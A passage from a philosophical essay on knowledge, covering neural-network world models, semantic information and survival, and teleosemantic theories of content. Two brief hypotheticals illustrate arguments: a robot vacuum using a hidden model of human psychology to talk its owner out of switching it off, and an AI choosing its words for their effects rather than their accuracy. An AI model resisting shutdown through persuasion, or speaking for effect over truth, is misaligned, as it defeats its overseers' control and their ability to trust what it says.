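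Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

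With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they could read the force better than the dimensions, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. This makes sense because two positions give the planet's velocity but don't pin down an ellipse well, so the network has to compute how the force will change the velocity.

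The network with the longer view also predicted the planets better. If knowledge is predictive power, then in this experiment the ellipse was better knowledge than the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world, and suspect that reliable predictions in unfamiliar cases require knowing the underlying mechanism. They may well be right, but the training data contained only planets. Newton's law is better to know if someone also wants to launch a rocket, but the orbits alone give no reason to consider rockets.

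Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test itself can destroy what a network has learned, because it retrains the network to give the force. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and used a single linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. On unfamiliar solar systems, these estimates had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true force, compared with about 0.05 after full retraining. The retraining examples all had a star of the same mass, and retraining had weakened the network's record of speed and distance.

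This is strong evidence that the network held more information about the force than the first test detected. But the readings were still wrong by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula that Internò and colleagues recovered contained some noise as well as a term like 1/r². Their explanation also fits the first of the original force tests better than the second. Vafa and colleagues used only our own solar system in the first test, but the five strange formulas came from the second, which used a network retrained on thousands of simulated systems whose stars had different masses.

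The two teams also test for different things. Internò and colleagues show that someone who already knows the force can find it in the network, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the network relies on it when the task changes. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner would want to run both tests. If an engineer could extract a theory of human psychology from the robot, but the robot couldn't apply it to anything new, the theory might be closer to the video footage than to the model that worried the owner.

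## Adaptation and persistence

An animal that remembers the colour of a lamp instead of where its food was will probably starve, even if it predicts well. Survival may therefore indicate which facts were worth storing. If things that fit their surroundings badly tend to disappear, an account of knowledge could use survival as its standard of success without adding a further goal.

The idea that knowledge is a fit with an environment is central to evolutionary epistemology, which studies knowledge as a product of natural selection. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz pointed to the body of a fish, whose shape and way of moving reflect how water flows. He thought that our inborn ways of perceiving fit the world for the same sort of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, selection produces and maintains the "fit" between our cognitive mechanisms and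 the world. The entry also describes a second programme in the field, which uses evolution as a model for the growth of ideas and scientific theories.

The psychologist Donald Campbell described a process in 1974 that covers both. It needs a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to keep the successful ones. The variation is blind, meaning that a variant isn't more likely to appear because it would work. Karl Popper saw the same pattern in science, where people propose theories and eliminate the bad ones through criticism, with the advantage that they can discard a bad theory instead of dying because of it. Henry Plotkin went furthest, concluding that adaptations themselves are knowledge.

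Unlike the puddle's shape, a trait produced by selection exists partly because of what it does. Streamlined fish are common because earlier fish of that shape left more descendants, whereas a smooth pebble in a stream reflects how water flows only because the water ground it into that shape. Selection therefore seems to give us a reason to call the fish's shape successful that doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

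### Organisms, lineages and information

Anyone who gives an account of this kind has to say what survives. Natural selection can preserve a fish's body plan for millions of years, though each individual fish dies. For Lorenz and Plotkin, then, what persists is mainly a design passed down a lineage.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started from the single organism. They described knowing as effective action by a living thing that maintains itself, as a cell does when its chemistry produces the membrane that holds that chemistry in. An action is effective, roughly, if it allows the organism to keep living in its surroundings. This standard is rather coarse, because if staying alive is all that counts, a bird with a broken wing knows as much as a healthy one for as long as it lives.

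The physicist David Deutsch defines knowledge as information that, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to stay there. A gene for a better fin leads to more fish with that gene, and people copy out a recipe that they like. Neither example requires anyone to believe anything, which makes the definition attractive to someone in Flint's position. The word "cause" excludes an inscription that has lasted only because it was carved in granite, since any other inscription in the same stone would have lasted as long.

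Chain letters count as knowledge under Deutsch's definition. A letter that promises bad luck to anyone who fails to copy it may outlast a kinder one, even if the promise is false. A supporter of Deutsch can answer that the letter contains knowledge of how to get people to copy letters, which seems fair. The accurate chart that went down with its ship is a harder case for the definition, because it no longer causes anything. To say that a ship's bridge is a suitable environment for the chart and the seabed isn't, we need to know what makes an environment suitable, and the obvious answer is that people on the bridge want to avoid reefs.

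### Exchanging the forests

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, formalized the organism's version. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing. An observer first chooses a system, an environment and a period of time. The observer also needs a viability function V, which measures how well the system maintains its own existence.

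One of their examples is a population of birds that have hidden food in the forest and remember where it is. Imagine moving each bird to another bird's forest, chosen at random. The birds still have the same memories, and the forests still contain the same food, but the memories no longer have anything to do with where the food is. In symbols, the move replaces the joint distribution p(x, y) of birds and forests with the product p(x)p(y). This brings their mutual information down to zero and leaves each one's own statistics unchanged. If more birds then starve over the following year, the information was keeping them alive, and its value is the viability they lost:

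value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert set V to minus the entropy of the system's state at the end of the period. A living bird stays within a small range of states, while a dead one can decay in a great many ways. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms is alive. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many states that the bacterium has little chance of being in a living one.

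Scrambling all the information at once shows that some of it mattered, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also blur some distinctions and keep others. In their simplest model, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places and starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about which one contains food. It can eat anything in its own place or an adjacent one, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Blurring those three together leaves about 1.37 bits and doesn't affect the agent's viability, but any further blurring would affect it. About 60 per cent of the agent's initial information is therefore semantic.

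This measure handles several of the cases where plain mutual information failed. A computer's casing lasts just as long if we swap its traces of light for those from another room, so the traces have no value for it. The same is true of the dark rectangle on the wallpaper. The measure also has a direction, because it tests whether the *system's* existence depends on the connection. A bacterium that finds food by following chemicals in the water has semantic information about its pond, but the pond normally has none about the bacterium.

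### How much a forager needs to know

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager. The forager burns fuel as it crosses a square field at constant speed. It collects any food within a distance r and detects food up to 4r away. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps that direction until it collects something. It dies when its fuel runs out, and Sowinski and colleagues used its average lifetime as the measure of its viability.

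They scrambled the connection by adding errors to the direction. The noise level η runs from 0 to 1. The error is equally likely to be anything up to η × 180 degrees either way, and each detection gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits of information. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

A forager doesn't have to aim exactly, because it collects anything it passes closely enough. Even for food at the limit of its range, its aim can be off by up to about 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is r/4r, or a quarter. This corresponds to η of about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. Foragers that received more than this lived almost as long as those with a perfect sensor, and the small difference came from slightly longer detours. Foragers that received less began to miss food, and their lifetimes fell sharply. We can't say what percentage of the information was unnecessary, because a perfect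 sensor would need infinitely many bits to specify a direction exactly. But a forager that received 10 bits could lose more than 6 of them with hardly any effect.

The threshold did not move when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, used the median lifetime instead of the average, or let the forager wander at random between meals. In the University of Rochester's *How do living things use meaningful information to survive?*, Sowinski illustrates the threshold with the example of moving a bird that lives in a forest. Moving it a hundred feet makes no difference to its survival, but after a thousand miles it knows nothing about where it is.

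The value of the information depends heavily on how easy it is to find food by accident. A forager with a useless sensor has an average lifetime of

V = T / (1 − v/v*)

where T is how long its starting fuel would last, v is its speed, and v* is a critical speed that falls as food becomes more plentiful. At two fifths of the critical speed, such a forager lives about 1.7 times as long as its starting fuel would last. Near the critical speed it is practically immortal, since it keeps running into food by chance. Giving it a good sensor would then add almost nothing, and neither would the information the sensor provides. This is a reasonable result about need, but it is a strange one about knowledge. Someone who knows where the wells are in a desert still knows it after a week of rain.

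Researchers have since found similar thresholds in models of Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose living things help to regulate its temperature, and of networks of linked oscillators (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025, *The Physics of Life*). *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) describes a finding that bacteria following chemical trails don't need the greatest possible mutual information to survive best. Their viability is more closely related to transfer entropy, which counts only what the present state of the surroundings adds to predicting a system's next state.

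*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the approach from information to calculation. It considers how much an agent improves its viability by working out its best action from what it already has in memory. This could give credit for working out 384,384 × 20,201, which shared information never did, but only if something's survival depends on the answer.

### Boulders in the right place

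A rock should score zero, and in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example its score is close to that. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how likely they are to be intact a year later. Even a hurricane, which needs a constant supply of energy to keep going, scores low, because over an hour it would last about as long above any other patch of warm ocean with cool air overhead.

But the result for rocks depends on which rocks we choose and how long we wait. Suppose a region starts with equal numbers of chalk and granite boulders, spread evenly over sheltered valleys and exposed ridges. After thousands of years, the weather has destroyed the chalk on the ridges. The remaining boulders are a third chalk in valleys, a third granite in valleys, and a third granite on ridges, and all of them are fairly safe. If we scramble their locations at random, one in nine (a third of a third) will be chalk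 on a ridge and will be gone in a few thousand years. Scrambling has reduced the boulders' chance of lasting from nearly 100 per cent to about 89, so by the definition they had semantic information about their surroundings.

A second measure from Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoids this problem. It scrambles transfer entropy, so it counts only information that a system acquires during the period studied, and the boulders acquire none. But it also leaves out what the birds already remembered about their food when the year began, which was the best example of knowledge.

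The boulders are not much of a problem for a defender, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an agent *to the extent that* it has a lot of semantic information, and the boulders have little. They also suggest searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting conditions that give the highest scores, so that an observer could find agents automatically, without anyone pointing them out beforehand. This is close to what Flint wanted for the shipping container. The search would be enormous, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert left it for future work.

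### The fox and the nest

Some birds lead a fox away from their nest by pretending to have a broken wing. If a fox comes on half of all days, the bird performs on those days only, and the fox catches her in one performance out of ten, she has a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given day. If the connection between her performances and the fox's visits were scrambled, so that she still performed on half of all days but at random, she would perform in front of the fox on only a quarter of days, and her chance of surviving would rise to 97.5 per cent.

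The information therefore has negative value for the bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation appears in their theory as negative value, and their example is a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But the bird was right about the fox every day, so the negative value in her case does not come from misrepresentation.

The answer is the opposite for her chicks. Assuming that the fox finds the nest whenever she doesn't draw it away, scrambling lowers the chicks' chance of surviving the day from 100 per cent to 75. So the information helps the lineage but harms the individual. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a measure based on the lineage's success, namely how much shorter our description of an organism could be if we knew the fitness of every possible type. The standard has to change again for a worker bee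 that dies stinging an intruder, because she usually has no descendants, although copies of her genes survive in the colony.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the observer choose what counts as the system, so an observer using their measure could avoid the problem and get a sensible answer by treating the bird and her chicks as one system. But the observer could equally well group the bird with the fox, and presumably includes the chicks because of having seen what the bird is protecting.

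Knowing how to end one's own life is a harder case for the organism's standard. This knowledge has negative value if a person acts on it, but much the same knowledge has positive value if they want to live, because it helps them avoid what could kill them. The sign changes with what the person wants, even if what they know about the world is identical. The measure therefore seems to describe the combined effect of knowledge and a goal, although the goal never appears in the formula.

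Most knowledge has little effect on survival, good or bad. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with one bit about where its food is and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its viability, which they call "meaningless". That use of the word is reasonable in a theory of what organisms need, but it would be hard to accept in a theory of knowledge. An astronomer's measurements of a distant galaxy would be meaningless to her except where they affected her survival, for example through her salary. The sunken chart has no meaningful information by this measure either. A chart in use might have some, because a ship with the wrong chart may sink, and the chart would be lost with it.

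The robot vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology would also score zero as long as the robot didn't use it. The score would rise sharply if the robot used the model to talk its owner out of switching it off, but the owner would have wanted to know about the model before then.

Useful falsehoods raise a different problem. People used to think that malaria came from bad air, so many of them kept away from marshes, where the mosquitoes were, and some lived longer as a result. Their information about marshes correctly counts as having positive value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the semantic content of a state as the probabilities of different external conditions given that state, after scrambling has removed everything that doesn't matter for viability. The state that made people turn back at a marsh was correlated with the presence of mosquitoes, so its content is roughly that mosquitoes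 are likely. That content is true and omits the mistake about the air.

We can still detect a difference between these people and others who know about mosquitoes. In a garden with fresh air and an open rain barrel, only the second group would think to cover the barrel. If we include enough gardens like this one, the second group's information will have a higher value. On this theory, however, the first group merely has less information and doesn't hold a false belief.

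Content of this kind can hardly be false, because it consists of actual frequencies. Suppose that when a bird's memory is in a certain state, there are nuts under the oak 95 per cent of the time, but today a squirrel has taken them. The state's content is that there is a 95 per cent chance of nuts, which is still correct. Negative value can't identify the error either, because value is averaged over the whole population, and memories like this one are valuable on average.

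### Whether survival is a goal

Researchers have given different answers to whether persistence replaces goals or is itself a goal that somebody has chosen in advance. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote in 2018 that the scientist who analyses a system determines the viability function, and that it isn't purely a property of the system. Sowinski and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, call viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from within the system. Bartlett and colleagues, also including Kolchinsky, call it an emergent property of how an agent and its environment interact, rather than an externally imposed utility function.

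The 2018 answer seems more accurate. Sowinski and colleagues chose average lifetime from several possible measures, and wrote the rule that a forager with no fuel is dead. Bartlett and colleagues describe viability, growth and replication as separate goals of living things, so survival is one of at least three goals, and these can conflict, as in the example of the bird and the fox.

McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, make the choice explicit with a function that marks each possible state of an organism "true" if the organism is alive and "false" if it isn't. They can then work out which starting conditions lead to death and from what cause. But a function that marks every state true or false is a goal predicate, and the researcher has to supply it before the analysis begins.

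Entropy was supposed to make that unnecessary, since we can calculate it without knowing what counts as alive. McShaffrey and Beer note that equating death with reaching the temperature and chemistry of the surroundings is in some ways misguided, because an organism dies long before it reaches that state. Entropy can also stay low after death. A bird frozen into a glacier may change less in a thousand years than a living bird does in a minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that a system with low entropy may no longer be viable, or even be the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

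They give three reasons why a viability function is still better than an ordinary goal chosen by an outsider. One is that it applies to every physical system, whether a rock, a person or a galaxy. But removing the minus sign from the formula gives an equally universal standard, by which whatever falls apart fastest does best.

They also argue that nearly any goal requires a system to keep existing, so viability captures something common to almost all goals. This holds for most goals most of the time, and it may explain why the measure gives sensible results for foragers and birds with hidden food. But the argument supports survival as a means, which depends on there being other goals for survival to serve. It also fails in the cases where a measure of survival most needs support, such as the bird with the fox.

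Their remaining suggestion is that we might derive viability from the dynamics. Many systems have attractors, which are states or cycles that they settle into and rarely leave. In the model with five places, an agent that goes too long without eating enters a "death" state, and its chance of leaving is about 1 in 10³⁴. An observer could find such states without being told which they were. But a healthy animal's normal condition may also be an attractor, and Bartlett and colleagues speak of avoiding a "death-like" one. The dynamics can show that there are two attractors and how to get from one to the other, but someone still has to say which is bad.

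The scrambling test, however, works with any standard. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) describes semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence", and uses the capacity of a communication channel as its viability function. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) separates the theory's two parts, whether a system has a causal channel to its environment and whether that channel contributes to survival. An observer of the container could answer the first question by intervening and watching what happened.

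Persistence has an advantage over a made-up predicate because most things we find in the world have lasted or were produced by something that lasted. No comparable process makes it common to find things that are good at disappearing. This explains, without reference to anyone's preferences, why there are birds that remember where their food is. But it explains equally well why there are chalk boulders in the valleys, which have no goals and lasted because they were sheltered from the wind.

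## Content from function: teleosemantics

A bird's memory of where it hid its nuts can be wrong, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, which reduced the memory's content to a frequency, provided no way to classify it as false. Teleosemantic theories are meant to explain such errors. They hold that content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. A part can have a function and fail to perform it, so if the bird's memory is supposed to match the place where the nuts are, it is false once the nuts have gone. The position of a chalk boulder on an exposed ridge isn't an error, because the boulder was never supposed to be anywhere in particular.

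This helps only if we can explain "supposed to" without relying on what somebody intends. Most defenders of teleosemantics turn to natural selection.

### Selected functions

A part's selected function is the effect that led selection to favour the part's ancestors. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes. Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. According to the leading theory, this helped striped zebras leave more offspring than plain ones. If so, keeping flies off helps explain why zebras have stripes today, and it is the stripes' selected function. Stripes also make zebras easy to draw, but this didn't affect how many foals they had, so it is a mere effect.

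Two effects can always occur together and still differ in this way. A heart that pumps blood also thumps. Collier (2018) points out in *Seeing Past Causes* that ancestral hearts would have been just as useful if they had been silent, but not if they had failed to pump. So there was selection *of* hearts that thump, but *for* pumping.

On this view, history determines a part's function, and the part's present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, which is why we can call it a bad heart. The stripped screw was a problem for the definition of know-how because it had only exchanged one pattern for another. If screws bred, and the ones that gripped had left more descendants, we could say the stripped screw fails at what it is for.

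Learning can give behaviors functions, just as natural selection can. In another of Garson's examples, an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one does, and the piercing cry persists because it has that effect.

### The frog and the pellet

In 1959 Jerry Lettvin and his colleagues reported that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one (quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*). If someone flicks a small black pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, some signal in its brain has linked the sight of the pellet to the movement of its tongue. Whether that signal was false depends on what it represents, and teleosemanticists disagree about what it represents.

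On Ruth Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, which is whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the system that aims the tongue is the consumer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the content of a signal depends on the consumer's function, which here is to feed the frog. The content is whatever the signal had to correspond to on past occasions for the consumer to perform that function and so help such systems spread. The frog was fed only when the signal corresponded to food, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time, and it was false when the pellet triggered it.

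A signal can have a meaning even if it is usually wrong. If nine out of ten tail slaps are false alarms, a slap still means danger, because the one accurate slap in ten explains why beavers dive when they hear one. An account based on how often slaps accompany danger could not give this result. Functions also restrict which mappings count. The length and direction of a honeybee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Countless other mappings between dances and places exist, but we can ignore them because they didn't help earlier bees find nectar.

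Millikan's method may put too much into the signal's content, though. A diseased fly didn't help any ancestral frog, and neither did a healthy one with a hungry crow standing beside it, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that it could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and it isn't. This reply may not be enough, because if most flies are healthy, a dark speck is evidence of healthy food in much the same way as it is evidence of food.

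Karen Neander starts with the producer of the signal and asks what selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to. The system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. For Neander, the signal therefore means roughly that something small, dark and moving is there, so a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food but hasn't misrepresented anything. Light reflected from the fly also causes the signal, but she excludes it from the content because the system responds to the object by responding to the light. Frogs can still make mistakes on this theory. One with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

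The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. Kimu enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to watch the sunrise. Natural selection favours their taste for red only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu's brain means that there are no snorf about, even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly approach a red flag planted among snorf.

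On Neander's theory, the state represents red, which is the more natural answer. But the flag example doesn't settle the matter, because Millikan distinguishes what causes a state from what it represents, and can say that the kimu have made a fatal mistake. She also asks how an animal could represent something as food if it could represent only what its senses react to, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

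### Worms that move sideways

Neander supports her view with Ewert's experiments on toads, which catch prey in much the same way as frogs. According to Ewert, a toad treats a long object, such as a strip of card, as prey if it moves lengthways like a worm, within limits, but not if it moves broadside on.

Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, describes the cells responsible, known as T5-2 cells. When they fire, the toad turns towards the object without further processing. One group of cells excites them and another inhibits them, and the balance makes them respond to moving, worm-like shapes. They also fire at a red earthworm that toads find distasteful, as Collier notes, but not at prey that doesn't look like a moving worm. Egan thinks these findings should end the dispute in Neander's favour.

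Collier argues that the toad's state has both contents. "Worm-like" explains how the circuit works, and "prey" explains why toads have a circuit with those sensitivities and why snapping is appropriate. Ewert himself writes of a "category prey", and reports that its boundary depends on the toad's motivation. In the mating season, toads look mainly for mates, and their thresholds for catching prey change. The experiments therefore seem to show what the cells respond to, which Millikan could accept, but they don't show that the state can't have other content.

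Egan also objects to teleosemantics as a whole. To explain how a toad recognises prey, scientists need to know what its cells react to and what the cells do next. Neither depends on the toad's ancestors. She accepts that we still need a standard of error, but finds one in the mathematical function a system computes. If an adding machine takes in 57 and 43 and ends in the state for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history.

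She seems to be right about the toad experiments. But the adding machine's mistake depends on an interpretation that assigns numbers to its physical states, and under another interpretation its final state represents 100. Something has to rule out the second interpretation, just as something had to for the rock that ran every program. The intentions of the machine's makers would rule it out, and a history of selection might too.

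### Desires and tasks

David Papineau's theory starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured that desire, and a belief's content is roughly the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. When a hungry man looks in the fridge, his desire is for food, and his belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip a success. Papineau relies on how we ordinarily explain action, not on anything like the toad experiments.

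The man also needs to believe that the fridge is in the kitchen and that he can walk there, so Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and compares the sets. Unusual desires are more of a problem, because somebody might want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree even though no process of selection has ever favoured doing so. Papineau can say that concepts get their contents from simpler beliefs and desires, and that people then recombine the concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this promising but short of detail.

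Papineau had less to say about frogs, which may have no beliefs or desires. In 1998 he held that nothing determines whether the frog's signal means food or a dark speck. By 2016 he had extended his theory to simpler animals. He now takes the signal's content to be whatever condition ensures that the resulting behaviour does its job, a view close to Millikan's.

Shea's account combines the task functions and exploitable relations that he used for the rat's place cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome counts as a task function only if a system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely passes. Some critics think Shea's requirements are too weak because they let the second plant pass.

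The frog's signal carries information about both food and dark specks, so we have to ask which correlation explains how the frog gets fed. It seems to be the correlation with food, for the same reason that distance mattered more than brightness to the rat. Shea draws his evidence from a series of cases in cognitive science and doesn't rely much on the frog.

### Properties that always occur together

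Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't choose between the candidates. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What the frog's signal represents depends on what selection favoured its detector for detecting.
2. In the frog's habitat, every fly is a small, dark, moving thing, and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly.
3. So snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally useful.
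4. So selection favoured detecting the one exactly as much as detecting the other.
5. So we can describe the detector's function in either way, and the content depends on which description we choose.

If this is right, whether the pellet fools the frog depends on us. Fodor knew that the second premise was unrealistic, but some animals come close to satisfying it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes neurons in dragonflies that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. When they fire, the dragonfly chases the target, and it catches prey 95 per cent of the time.

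The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. The heart's thumping and pumping also always went together, but only the pumping helped. To find what selection favoured, we have to ask what made a difference to survival. Being nutritious certainly did, since frogs that ate pellets would have starved.

But looking dark and moving also made a difference. A motionless fly is just as nutritious, but no frog would have eaten it. The colour and movement of flies belong to the chain of causes that kept frogs alive, unlike the noise of the heart. This problem remains even if many dark specks aren't flies. Neander illustrates it with antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them graze on higher ground, where the richer pasture made them healthier and they had more young. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects.

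Millikan and Neander respond by choosing different links in the chain. Nicholas Agar keeps both properties, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties go together. Bergman argues that the frog's content is indeterminate, but harmlessly so, like the meaning of a vague word, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs don't share the problem. This seems sensible, since nothing a frog does depends on the difference between food and specks that look like food.

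A further difficulty arises for anyone who wants content to be a plain physical fact. Neander prefers her answer partly because it explains visual processing, while others prefer "food" because it explains why snapping makes sense. If the right content depends on what a scientist wants to explain, it depends on a goal, though not the frog's. (Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that teleosemantics accounts for content at all, as opposed to some poorer relation between an animal and the world. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection requires teleosemantics to meet two separate criteria, one about truth and one about distinguishing different descriptions of the same thing.)

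### Senders and receivers in a crowded brain

A frog detects prey with its eyes and catches it with its tongue, so it is fairly easy to say where the signal starts and what uses it. Artiga gives the general pattern in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*. A state M represents a situation S if M passes from a sender to a receiver, the sender's function is to produce M when S holds, and the receiver's function is to respond to M in a particular way. Meerkats fit this pattern well because they have different alarm calls for mammals, snakes and birds, and each call prompts a suitable escape.

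Most of the human brain isn't organized like this. A single part may have many connections, some states have no direct link to the senses or the muscles, and signals travel back as well as forward. Peter Godfrey-Smith worries that we could describe a neuron's firing as sending a signal, receiving one or being one, depending on how we divide up the brain.

Artiga answers that neuroscientists already argue about such divisions on the basis of evidence. The usual view of face recognition is that the occipital face area processes faces first and sends its results to the fusiform face area. But some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that something is a face, which suggests that the fusiform area may come first. Such evidence can help settle which area sends to which, but it is less helpful if signals go both ways, because each area is then both a sender and a receiver,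 and we can't work out what either is for without considering the other. Artiga proposes extending the theory with models of signalling from evolutionary game theory, some of which include more complicated arrangements. Shea avoids the problem by not requiring a division into senders and receivers.

### Maps that people fit to the world

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski generalises the idea from natural selection to any optimisation process. A symbol means whatever it has been "optimized to accurately reflect". He came to this view through a puzzle about maps. A map seems to get its meaning from the people who make and read it, but they can give it meaning only because they have beliefs. If beliefs are also maps, they need readers of their own, and so on without end. Demski answers that a belief gets its meaning from the process that shaped it, which needn't involve a reader.

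His definition also explains why a chart is about the coast and the coast isn't about the chart, which mutual information couldn't explain. We could make the two match better by redrawing the chart or by dredging the harbour. Surveyors redraw the chart, so the chart is the one that has meaning. In the same way, someone who wants to say something true chooses words to fit the facts instead of changing the facts.

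An architect's drawing is a problem for this explanation. Builders lay bricks until the house matches the drawing, so by Demski's definition the house seems to be about the drawing. Millikan treats instructions separately from descriptions, and Demski would probably have to do something similar. He acknowledges that the idea of optimising one side to fit the other may be complicated.

Lies are another difficulty, as Demski himself points out. Suppose a wrecker tells a ship's captain that the reef is to the north when it is to the south. The wrecker didn't choose his words for accuracy, so it isn't clear what they mean under the definition. Demski therefore gives up the idea that an utterance has a single meaning. He distinguishes what the speaker wants the audience to believe, what information the speaker is trying to represent, and what the words mean in the community that uses them. He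 treats this community as a kind of agent that maintains a shared map by objecting to lies and by correcting people's usage even when everyone understood them. The wrecker's words are false by the community's map, and he is lying because he wants the captain to believe something he doesn't believe himself.

This deals well with the ordinary liar. It is less convincing if the wrecker has such a bad reputation that he tells the truth and expects the captain to believe the opposite. He still wants the captain's belief to differ from his own, but many people would hesitate to call a true statement a lie.

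Demski also considers an agent that chooses everything it says for the consequences, as he fears a capable AI might. Such an agent might never choose its words for accuracy, and then by his definition they would mean nothing. He isn't persuaded by this objection, because accuracy can be a dependable subgoal even for an agent with other goals. But on this answer, what the agent's words mean depends on its subgoals.

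### What would make it knowledge

Teleosemantics is a theory of content, and a false belief has as much content as a true one. Knowledge also requires at least truth, and Smith's ten coins showed that truth isn't enough. A frog whose visual system is so badly damaged that it signals at random will occasionally signal when a fly happens to be passing. The signal is then true and the frog eats, but it didn't know that the fly was there. For the frog to know, its signal would have to be true because of the way it arose.

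Millikan's theory contains something close to this condition. She calls a process "Normal" when it works in the way that explains its past successes, however rare these were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues in her later work that representations produced in the Normal way always carry natural information about their contents. We could therefore say that a state is knowledge when its content is true and the state came to be true in the Normal way. This excludes the damaged frog. It probably excludes Smith too, because whatever usually makes beliefs about future appointments true had nothing to do with the coins in his own pocket.

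But this definition is built from Millikan's ideas, and her claim about information is not by itself a theory of knowledge. The definition also leaves a hard case, in which someone in a laboratory flicks ninety-nine pellets past a healthy frog for every real fly. When the fly comes, the frog's visual system works just as it did for its ancestors, and the signal is true. Whether the frog knows that there is food depends on whether "Normal" applies to the frog's surroundings as well as its brain.

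This definition works better than the one based on survival for the chart that sank with its ship. Surveyors made the chart in the usual way for sailors to use, so it still has true content, even though it can no longer help anyone survive.

### Whether selection is a goal

Garson insists that selected functions don't depend on anyone's values, goals or research interests. This gives selection an advantage over the viability measure, where we could reverse the standard by removing a minus sign. "Keeps flies off" and "attracts flies" are both goal predicates, but only the first helps to explain why zebras have stripes, so nobody has to choose between them.

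An effect can explain why something exists without being its function. Larry Wright once proposed that the function of X is Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright accepted. A man grabs a live electric pole, and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets current through him, but that isn't what the grip is for. Wright then required the effect to be a "virtue", which in biology means that it is adaptive. Outside biology, we would need to know what makes an effect a virtue, and for whom.

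Other philosophers exclude the pole by requiring selection among things that copy themselves, which would also exclude hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach. Garson considers this requirement arbitrary. He thinks that neurons that outlast their neighbours because of what they do thereby gain functions, even though neurons don't copy themselves. He tries to exclude the rocks by requiring the competitors to belong to a population. These restrictions may well pick out the things that biologists credit with functions, but they don't explain why having ancestors or rivals should mean that a thing is *supposed* to do anything.

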